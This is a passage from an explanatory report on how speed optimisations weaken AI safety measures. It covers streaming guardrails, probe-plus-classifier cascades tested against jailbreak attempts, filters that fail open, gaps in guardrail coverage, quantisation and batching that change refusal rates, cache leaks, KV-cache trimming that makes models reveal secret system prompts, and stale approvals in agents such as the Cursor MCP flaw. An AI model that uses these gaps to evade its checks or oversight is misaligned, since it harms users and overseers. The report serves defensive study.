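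NVIDIA describes the default in two ways that don't quite match. In *Stream Smarter and Safer*, each token goes to the user as the model writes it, and a copy goes into a buffer for checking. With the timings above, the user would see text after 400 milliseconds and have about 250 tokens by the time the first check finished. The configuration guide describes a system that collects 200 tokens, sends them and then checks them. The user would then wait about 2.9 seconds for unchecked text, when checked text could have arrived after 3.5 seconds. In this second version, sending text before checking it would bring only a modest gain in speed unless the chunks are small.

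*Stream Smarter and Safer* also contrasts early detection with streaming on against "delayed detection of issues" with it off. This is true if the delay is measured from when the model writes the text. But with streaming off, nobody outside the system sees the answer before it is checked, so the delay does not harm the user.

NeMo can also run several rails in parallel with each other, which is a separate optimisation. The system can still hold the answer until every rail has finished. However, some input rails change the text, for instance by removing a customer's name, so another rail running at the same time may check a different version of the request from the one the model receives. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that such changes can cause race conditions and erroneous results, and recommends running those rails one after another.

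### Classifiers that judge unfinished text

A classifier built for complete answers is an inefficient way to monitor a stream. If it checks a 320-token answer every 32 tokens and starts from the beginning each time, it reads 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 320. The total is 1,760 tokens, more than five times the length of the answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a model that reads each token once and labels the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe.

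Training such a model requires knowing where in an answer the harm begins, but existing labels usually cover whole answers. Zhao and colleagues estimated the starting point by truncating each harmful answer after every token and having several language models continue each truncated version. They marked a token as the start if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the truncated text itself unsafe. Without the second test, the method might mark a token in a harmless opening because models tended to continue it unsafely.

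Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial, which prevents false alarms from a single odd token. It is about two points less accurate on average than the version that reads complete answers. To measure delay, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The model's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time, though even then the flag can come after the user has read half the sentence. On 569 samples that also included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens (1.6 seconds at 80 tokens a second) in about 67% of cases.

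Zhao and colleagues also combined the classifier with CARE, a method that applies the hold-and-roll-back design of systems such as Speck to text. CARE keeps a buffer of 40 tokens. If the classifier flags the text, CARE rolls back and has the model try again, up to five times. The share of answers judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, a little under a second at 80 tokens a second.

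Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict and that whole answers take too long. Their guardrail checks one short chunk, usually a sentence, while the main model writes the next, and shows the user only chunks that have passed. They estimated the delay by replaying answers with an average of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and 36 milliseconds per check:

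- If the model stops for every check, the delay is 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds.
- If the checks overlap with writing, the delay is 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because the model needs at least 62.5 milliseconds to write each chunk and only the final check adds a wait.
- At 320 tokens a second the model writes chunks slightly faster than the guardrail can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

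At ordinary speeds, then, holding the text until it passes adds almost nothing if the guardrail is quick enough.

Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged about 70% and 9.3% on the same tests. One benchmark came from the dataset Yu and colleagues used to train SentGuard. Excluding it gives a fairer comparison, with detection rates of about 91% for SentGuard and 78% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Holding each sentence until it has been checked ensures that none is released without a verdict, but some verdicts will be wrong, and a sentence that looks harmless on its own may be the start of something harmful.

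*Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures how far a guardrail falls behind by dividing the time it takes to reach one verdict by the time the model takes to write one token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. Between 1 and 2, roughly one extra token is released, and the number grows in proportion to the ratio. A 600-millisecond guardrail on a model that writes a token every 12.5 milliseconds has a ratio of 48, so nearly 50 tokens are released between the offending token and the verdict. Holding tokens in a buffer prevents this, but if the guardrail needs a separate verdict for each token, the text appears only as fast as the guardrail can check it.

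*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measures exposure as the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the guardrail acts, which accuracy scores for complete answers don't count. It also measures the probability of interrupting a harmless video, since a guardrail that stopped every video would allow no exposure. The guardrail can achieve zero exposure by examining the generator's internal data for each chunk of video before the system turns that data into pictures.

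### A cheap check on everything, an expensive one on a few

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that screened requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks on input and output with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This made the guardrail stronger but increased its compute by about 50%. They then put a lighter check in front of it, which in the final version is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already computes during generation. In their example with Google's open Gemma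 models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

The probe examines every conversation. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to the larger classifier and combines the two scores. The table compares the versions. Testers tried to bypass each one, and a "serious flaw" is one that let them get detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

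| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

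The final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older design added about 24%, as the 2025 system did. The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts on the final version, compared with two in 226,000 on the single classifier and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. The improvement over the older design is fairly clear, but the difference from the single classifier could be chance.

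The final version ran in shadow mode on a month of real traffic and would have refused 0.05% of requests. This rate isn't comparable to SentGuard's 7.41% false-alarm rate, because SentGuard's benchmarks contain many borderline cases, whereas most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues designed the classifiers for streaming, so a flag blocks the rest of the answer but doesn't retract what the user has already received. When they compared classifiers on stored attempts, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even in the last line. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attackers' success.

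### What the guardrail doesn't cover

A cheap first check saves money because most traffic never reaches the expensive second one. In Anthropic's system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which therefore could not correct the probe's mistakes on the other 94.5%. If a first check flags 98% of harmful requests and a second confirms 95% of those, together they catch 93.1%. Designers can miss fewer harmful requests by making the first check over-sensitive, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers the second check.

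Anthropic's combination of a probe and a larger classifier let through fewer stored attacks than the larger classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the better detection to the probe and the classifier making different mistakes. Unlike Cloudflare's defence for suspicious Workers, Anthropic's system can escalate before the answer is finished, because the probe runs throughout generation.

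Sampling is another way to save computing. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail built into the model it protects. The guardrail can score the text only once every *p* tokens. Each score takes all the earlier text into account, so skipping tokens delays detection but leaves no text unchecked, provided the system also scores the end of the answer. With *p* set to 20, the system can release up to 19 more tokens before it detects a problem, or about a quarter of a second of text. Checking only one answer in 20 would save a similar amount of computing but leave 95% of answers unchecked.

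*PGuard* also avoids part of the delay. The model has to process the request before it can start writing, and the guardrail produces its verdict during that step. The verdict is ready before the first token, so the designer no longer has to choose between holding the response for 600 milliseconds and starting it before the check finishes.

*FreoStream* (2026) tries to reduce false alarms by sending flagged text to a slower verifier that reasons about what is likely to come next. Generation continues while the verifier runs, and stops only if both checks find the text unsafe. This avoids many needless interruptions, but it can also expose users to unsafe text for longer, because they can keep reading until the verifier finishes unless the application holds the text back.

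Time limits can remove a check altogether. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The reply carries the normal success code, with an error message in the filter results, and Microsoft advises developers to look for that message. An application that does so can refuse to display the answer, which makes the system as a whole fail closed. One that ignores the message fails open, probably most often under heavy load, when the filter is most likely to be late.

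OpenAI gives the opposite advice for agents that do authorised security work, telling developers to check each sensitive tool call before it runs and to fail closed if the review times out or is unavailable. OpenAI's Guardrails library has two modes for handling errors in a guardrail's own execution, and the developer has to choose between them.

Some guardrails are designed not to cover every action. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. Suppose a reception agent passes a customer to a refunds agent, which passes the result to an agent that writes the reply. Neither guardrail runs on the refunds agent, the only one that moves money. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put a check beside the tool that performs the action.

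Tool guardrails apply to tools that the developer defines as functions, but not to tools hosted by OpenAI or to the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands and edit files. A developer who wants to check shell commands needs another method, such as human approval. Azure's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. OpenAI says the rule on the first agent exists because input guardrails are meant for the user's input, so these limits come from product design and not necessarily from a wish for speed. They still leave gaps in coverage, and a developer who has switched on "guardrails" may assume that they cover everything the agent does.

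### Whether the system can take text back

Vendors have a reasonable case for the faster modes. Delay inconveniences users, and most requests are harmless, so most of the waiting protects nobody. Vendors also disclose the risk more openly than some database makers did. Microsoft recommends its asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative-writing assistants, and its default mode for chatbots in regulated industries. AWS warns that unscanned chunks may contain inappropriate content. NVIDIA states that when a rail blocks something in the default streaming mode, the user has already received it.

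But these warnings are for developers. The person who reads the answer didn't choose the setting and usually doesn't know about it. The case for sending text without holding it also gets weaker as guardrails get faster. Doing so saves 200 milliseconds in the timing example, but would save almost nothing with SentGuard's 36-millisecond check.

The remaining argument is that an application can withdraw text after displaying it. NVIDIA leaves this to the developer, whose program receives an error message and who must decide how it handles text already on the screen. Withdrawal works well if a shop's chatbot starts to answer a question about politics, since replacing the answer a second later leaves little harm done, but it works badly when reading the text is itself harmful, as with a stranger's phone number, which fits easily into 16 tokens.

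How much the length of the exposed text matters depends on the type of harm. The first sixteen tokens of a long set of dangerous instructions are probably useless, so stopping the answer there prevents nearly all of the damage, but a thousand characters might be enough to cause harm. Someone trying to extract such instructions also has no reason to use an application that deletes them. They can connect to the service through their own program and keep every token that arrives, so the withdrawal message has no effect.

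Withdrawing an answer also depends on a person reading it from a screen. A voice assistant may already have spoken the words. If another program receives the answer, it may already have acted on the first line, in which case the developer needs a way to reverse that action.

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft agrees to defend customers against certain copyright claims over text its models generate. That commitment might not cover text that the asynchronous filter flags as protected only after it has been sent, even if the application then removes it from the screen.

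## Batching and shared caches in model serving

Guardrails check individual requests and answers. Developers also test the model before release, for example by measuring how often it refuses harmful requests, and rely on the results after release. They assume that the server handles each request separately and runs the same model they tested. But to save time and money, many servers process different people's requests together, reuse stored computations, or run a compressed copy of the model.

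### How a model server saves work

To generate one token, a server reads the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, from memory. Batching lets many requests share each read, much as group commit lets many transactions share one disk write. Suppose a step that generates one token per request takes 20 milliseconds, whether the batch holds one request or 32. The server can then generate 50 tokens a second for a single user, or 1,600 in total for 32 users. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so its size depends on how busy the service is.

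For each token in a prompt, the model calculates keys and values, which are numbers it uses to process later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recalculating them at every step. With prompt caching, it keeps them after the request ends and reuses them for other prompts that begin with the same text. After processing "Summarise this report for a doctor", the server can reuse most of that work for "Summarise this report for a lawyer". Adding "Please" to the front of the second prompt would prevent this, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it.

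Some services store whole answers and return an old one when a new question looks similar enough. Operators can also quantise the model, storing its parameters at lower precision, or shrink the KV cache by discarding entries that seem unimportant.

### Why batch size can change an answer

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the result of a longer sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the example of adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If the computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel out and the total is 0.1.

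Running a language model requires many long sums, which a graphics processor divides among its cores. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums for different requests. In a small batch, giving each core whole sums would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the last few digits of the total.

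The same input can produce different outputs because the server processes it in a batch that varies with how many other people are using the service. Engineers often attribute the variation to cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this plays no part in ordinary model serving, where running the same batch twice gives identical results.

The same prompt can give different answers even at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model always choose the highest-scoring token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

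Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The company had not put much effort into optimising the fix.

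Prompt caching can also change the order of additions. Suppose the server processes tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Some software handles the two groups separately, which takes five blocks instead of the four needed for all 128 tokens together. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of graphics processors can also change answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

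### Whether batching changes refusals

Batching can also change whether a model refuses a request, when refusing and complying are nearly tied. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts at different batch sizes on three small models. Automatic scoring found a changed result in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of tests of general ability. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 genuine. The rest were scoring errors, for instance where the model had refused both times in different words. This reduced the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

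A larger comparison of 15 models found no general tendency for batching to weaken safety. Safety results changed about as often as other results, and 159 changes went from compliance to refusal, compared with 81 in the other direction. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models and was highest in those whose output wording changed most with batch size. An operator could therefore use changes in wording to decide which models need closer testing.

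Kadadekar also reran 55 of the prompts whose scores had changed in the first experiment. The standard software changed the result for 22 of them, and software that kept the order of additions fixed changed none. So for those models and that server, the changes came from the order of additions.

A further experiment tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes, 28 were towards unsafe answers. However, the experiment confirmed in only 22% of cases that requests had shared a batch, so it is weak evidence either way.

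Ordinary randomness has a larger effect than batching. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, where the model chooses tokens more randomly. These rates come from different prompts and models, so they aren't directly comparable with Kadadekar's. But they mean that one changed answer is poor evidence of a less safe model. To show a loss of safety, a researcher has to find a rise in the overall rate of harmful answers.

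### Another user's data

Caches have caused more direct harm. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The problem was in a cache of user information, not in the language model. OpenAI kept this cache in a system called Redis so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request.

OpenAI's servers shared a pool of connections to Redis and used them asynchronously. Each connection returned responses in the order of the requests, and the software assumed that the next response belonged to the current request. A fault in an open-source library made the following possible:

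1. The server requested user A's data over a shared connection.
2. It cancelled the request before reading the response.
3. The connection went back into the pool with A's data still waiting in it.
4. The server used the same connection to request user B's data, and received A's.

Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error. If the type happened to match, the response looked valid and B could see A's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI changed its server in a way that accidentally caused many more cancellations.

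Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed the payment-related information of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else, because that required a subscriber to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page.

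The server had identified B as the requester but did not confirm that the data it received belonged to B. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that cached data matches the user who requested it. This check takes far less time than the database query that the cache avoids, so it preserves most of the speed gained from caching.

### What a shared prompt cache reveals

A cache can also leak information without returning anyone's data. As with the processor caches in Spectre, a fast response reveals that someone has used the same data recently. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent long prompts of random letters from one account, then sent prompts beginning with the same letters from another account and timed the responses. If those responses were reliably faster than responses to fresh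 prompts, the two accounts shared a cache.

Gu and colleagues detected prompt caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one cache among all their customers. Someone who guessed the beginning of a long prompt could in principle find out whether another customer had recently sent it. The researchers could not recover an unknown prompt word by word, because they could not reliably detect whether one extra token was in the cache, and each guess was itself cached, which spoiled any repeat measurement. The danger is greater for a standard form with only a name or a diagnosis to fill in, because there are fewer possibilities to try.

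At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI had shared a cache between customers for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, but stopped before publication. For the chat models tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only among users in the same organisation, as their documentation stated.

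Giving each user a separate cache removes the privacy risk. It should keep much of the speed, since different users' prompts seldom begin with the same long text. A provider could instead delay cached responses so that they take as long as uncached ones. Customers would then gain nothing from the cache, but the provider would still save computation.

A cache of whole answers replaces the model's output, unlike prompt caching, which is meant to leave it unchanged. Suppose one parent asks a medical chatbot how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old, and the next asks about a four-month-old. If the two questions are similar enough to match in the cache, the second parent could get the first parent's answer. A guardrail may have approved that answer, but for a different question. This is worse than a cached verdict that has gone out of date, because the answer was never right for the second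 parent. The system could recheck the stored answer together with the new question, which would still take less computation than generating a new answer.

### Compressed models

Quantisation changes the model itself. Developers usually test a model with 16 bits per parameter, but the copy on a phone or laptop often has only four. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six models with their originals. In ten copies, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Scores on a standard measure of answer quality fell by no more than about two points in any of these ten, and rose by more than eight in two of them. An operator who tested only quality would probably have approved all ten.

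Seven of those ten copies used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit compression methods. According to the language model that judged the answers, a third 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed refusals by more than 2.73 points, and neither did any format with more bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict the damage. No person checked the judge's labels, and the largest models compared had about seven billion parameters.

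*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured variation and safety loss separately. In one test, each of three small models had to continue a reply that had already begun to comply with a harmful request. The table shows the share of prompts for which compression changed the verdict on the answer, and the resulting change in the overall rate of harmful answers.

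| Model | 8-bit: verdicts changed | 8-bit: change in harmful rate | 4-bit: verdicts changed | 4-bit: change in harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

Only the rise of 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant. Llama-3.2-3B had slightly more changed verdicts at 4 bits, but as many answers became harmless as became harmful. Someone who looked only at individual answers would have thought the two models were equally affected. Kaya also labelled a sample of answers by hand and estimated a larger rise for Qwen2.5-3B of 19.4 points, though with a wide margin of error (6 to 33).

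A second test used prompts written to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them before compression to 4 bits and 34.8% after. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so compression did not make it better at recognising harm. The other two models showed no significant change.

To find out why the effects differed, Kaya added random errors to the parameters, as large as those from 4-bit rounding. On average, these had almost no effect on the rate of harmful answers, so the changes came from the particular pattern of rounding errors in each compressed copy and not merely from their size. This may help explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests over 20 percentage points less often than the original, but Kaya's copies, made with the same two methods, did not become significantly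 more compliant. The two researchers also used different prompts and software. Kaya recommends comparing each compressed copy with its original and using 8 bits where memory allows.

### Instructions that the cache drops

A model can lose its safety instructions if the server trims its KV cache, even when the model itself is unmodified. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, is an obvious target for trimming because the server stores it for every conversation. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five trimming methods on two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each system prompt contained a task and an instruction not to reveal the prompt.

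When the secrecy instruction came first, the models generally kept doing the task well as the researchers trimmed more of the cache, but they began to reveal the prompt when asked. Several methods had discarded much more of the secrecy instruction than of the task instructions. At very high levels of trimming, the leaks decreased again because the models had lost the text they would have revealed. Putting the secrecy instruction last protected it better but made the models worse at the task.

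Chen and colleagues proposed trimming every instruction by the same proportion. If a system prompt has 100 tokens of safety instructions and 300 tokens about the task, and the server keeps half, an ordinary method might keep 20 safety tokens and 180 task tokens, whereas the proposed method would keep 50 and 150. Proportional trimming improved the average result for all five methods on a score that combined doing the task with keeping the prompt secret, although some gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

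Letting the developer mark essential phrases that the server must never discard also improved the scores. Both remedies require someone to identify the separate instructions in advance. The experiments covered only system prompts trimmed before the conversation began. They measured secrecy and did not test whether the models gave more dangerous answers.

### Anthropic's serving faults

The safety effects of the faults that Anthropic reported in September 2025 are unknown. In August and early September, some users of its Claude models received noticeably worse answers. McAllister (2025), in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, attributes this to three overlapping faults:

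- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at its peak.
- A misconfigured performance optimisation occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A fault in an approximate method for selecting tokens sometimes removed the best candidate.

Before picking each of Claude's tokens, the server narrows the list to the most likely candidates. Finding them exactly is slow when the model is spread across many chips, so Anthropic used a faster method that could make mistakes among the least likely ones, which would rarely matter. At certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, a compiler bug made the method drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August.

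Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Even without a deliberate policy, a fault that depends on batch size can make answers vary with how busy the service is.

The company described all three faults as quality problems, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on its status page, uses the same term. Neither document reports more harmful answers or fewer refusals. But McAllister acknowledges that Anthropic's evaluations, including those for safety, missed the degradation users had noticed. The faults therefore aren't evidence of a safety loss, though the evaluations could have missed one.

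Anthropic switched to the exact method of selecting tokens, which by then was only slightly less efficient. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers customers use, where a routing error would also affect the tests.

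## AI agents: what changes between approval and action

A fault in a model server changes the model's output. When the model controls an agent, that output also determines which files the agent deletes and which payments it makes. The agent takes seconds to decide on each step, and the facts it relies on can change in that time.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It observes something, such as a web page, then the language model plans the next step and the agent calls a tool to carry it out. The result becomes the next observation. *SPORK* (2026) explains that each stage has to wait for the one before. The agent can't call the tool until the model has finished writing the call, and the model can't continue until the result arrives.

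Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a train ticket if it costs less than £60. The agent reads a price of £55, spends ten seconds working out what to click, and clicks "buy". If the price rises to £80 during those ten seconds, the agent breaks the user's rule even though it compared the numbers correctly. An input guardrail wouldn't help, because it checks the user's request, which hasn't changed.

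A processor typically runs ahead of a check for about 100 nanoseconds. Ten seconds is 100 million times longer. Attackers in the file races had to slow down the programs they targeted, but an ordinary web page may change several times in ten seconds without an attack.

The gap between approval and action exists because models are slow, not because of optimisation. Having the model check again before acting doesn't close the gap, because the second check takes several more seconds. The final check has to be done by something much faster than the model.

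### TOCTOU-Bench

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use flaws in agents built on language models. Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from 66 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They excluded tasks that test for hidden malicious instructions. They also excluded tasks that need fewer than two tool calls, because the flaw requires one call that checks and another that acts.

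They labelled the tasks by hand, using the correct sequence of tool calls for each. A task counts as vulnerable if one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting, although a colleague could take the hour in between. By this test, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. The label means that a change between the calls could make the agent act wrongly, whether or not one occurred.

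Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Prompt rewriting** rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring** asks GPT-4o which pairs of tools would be risky in sequence, then halts the agent before it completes such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% of those the agent produced.
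- **Tool fusing** joins a risky pair into one tool, so that the agent doesn't stop to think between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent made) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If both figures refer to all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable trajectories fell from about eight to about five, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

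The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the vulnerable plans in 55 of the 66 tasks (83%). It most likely counts only the sequences that the automatic monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. In that case, the remaining 8% is what the monitor could still detect, and most vulnerable sequences went undetected.

Even if the 8% figure is accurate, an agent doing 100 such tasks a day would leave a gap in about eight of them. Fusing shortens those gaps but doesn't close them. It also prevents the model from judging the first result before acting on it. That is fine if the agent only needs to look up an address and send a message there, but not if it must read an email before deciding whether to forward it.

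### Ten browser agents

Very little other work exists on time-of-check to time-of-use flaws in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on how to control what agents do to the machines they run on, and only two, including *Mind the Gap*, are about these flaws. The survey doesn't claim to be complete, and it omits at least one relevant study, *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026). That study reports gaps of more than three seconds in agents that operate a desktop computer, and proposes comparing a fresh screenshot with the earlier one before each click.

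In the survey's other paper, *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents, whose models typically needed 5 to 15 seconds for each step. They built nine web pages that changed on a fixed schedule while the agent was planning, and added five cases on real websites.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | An advertisement loads on top of the button the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
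| Data | A price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy at up to $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The seven agents that failed the layout tests click at a position on the screen, regardless of what is there when they click. The other three select an element of the page, such as a particular button, so they either act on the right element or find that it has gone. A file handle has the same advantage over a file name. Selecting an element doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price beside it changes.

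On the real websites, the mistakes were minor. Agents opened the wrong promotion on eBay or Amazon when the display rotated, or reported an outdated share price. The study shows that agents act on outdated pages under normal conditions, but it records no financial loss and doesn't estimate how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

Jiang and colleagues proposed a check immediately before each action. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's content and layout. If it records any before the agent acts, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. On one of the ten agents, the check reduced the share of cases with a failure from 100% to zero, over ten runs of each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages may change made no measurable difference.

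A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between this check and the action. The researchers tried to time page changes to fall within it and succeeded in two of 1,000 attempts with one method and three of 1,000 with another. To remove the gap, they suggest that browsers accept an action with a condition attached, such as "click only if the price is still $500", and check the condition and act as one step.

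The perfect score should be treated with some caution because the test counted wrong actions, not finished tasks. An agent that stopped whenever anything on the page moved would score equally well, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless advertisement can trigger their check. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses a fairer pair of measures: how often an action goes ahead after it has become invalid, and how often a valid action still goes ahead.

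### Approvals that outlive a change

Many agents pause before a risky action so that a person or another model can approve it. The approval takes time to arrive, so it may be out of date the first time the agent uses it. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured this in five simulated control systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. They used a fixed rule as the approver to isolate the effect of delay. After a delay of eight simulation steps, 3.4% to 24.7% of the initially correct approvals were no longer correct, depending on the system.

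Each approval then had its own time limit, based on how close the system was to breaking the rule and how quickly it had been changing. If the rule allows a network to lose at most 10% of its data, and the loss is 6% and has been changing by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%, though some of the improvement may come from blocking more actions. The time limit is an estimate, so a sudden change can still invalidate an approval early.

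Software that stores an approval can rely on it for months. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, stored approvals. Cursor connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. A software project can include a file that lists each tool's name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve a tool the first time it appeared, then stored the approval under the tool's name. If someone with access to the shared project later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking again.

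Cursor remembered a user's approval of a command so that it didn't have to ask again every time the user opened the project. But it also applied that approval to a different command with the same name, which broke the condition that the command run must be the one approved. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10.

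The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a repaired version on 29 July. The new version asks for approval again after any change to a tool's entry, even an added space. This keeps most of the convenience, because these entries rarely change. But the approval still covers only the text of the entry. If the command starts a program stored elsewhere, an update to that program changes what runs without changing the text.

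Cursor was not unusual. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined software for running agents and found that what ran could change after approval in four of the eight products where this could be measured. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which each approval is valid for one execution and only while the relevant facts stay the same. If a manager approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval is no longer valid.

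In other products, the action could come before the user had decided anything, a failure of precedence. SC Media reported a separate flaw in Cursor, also repaired, in which an edit the agent suggested reached the disk and could start a program even if the user rejected it. Rashidi describes two flaws in older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One let a project's code run before the user had confirmed that they trusted it, and the other let the project send out data, including access keys. Anthropic has fixed both.

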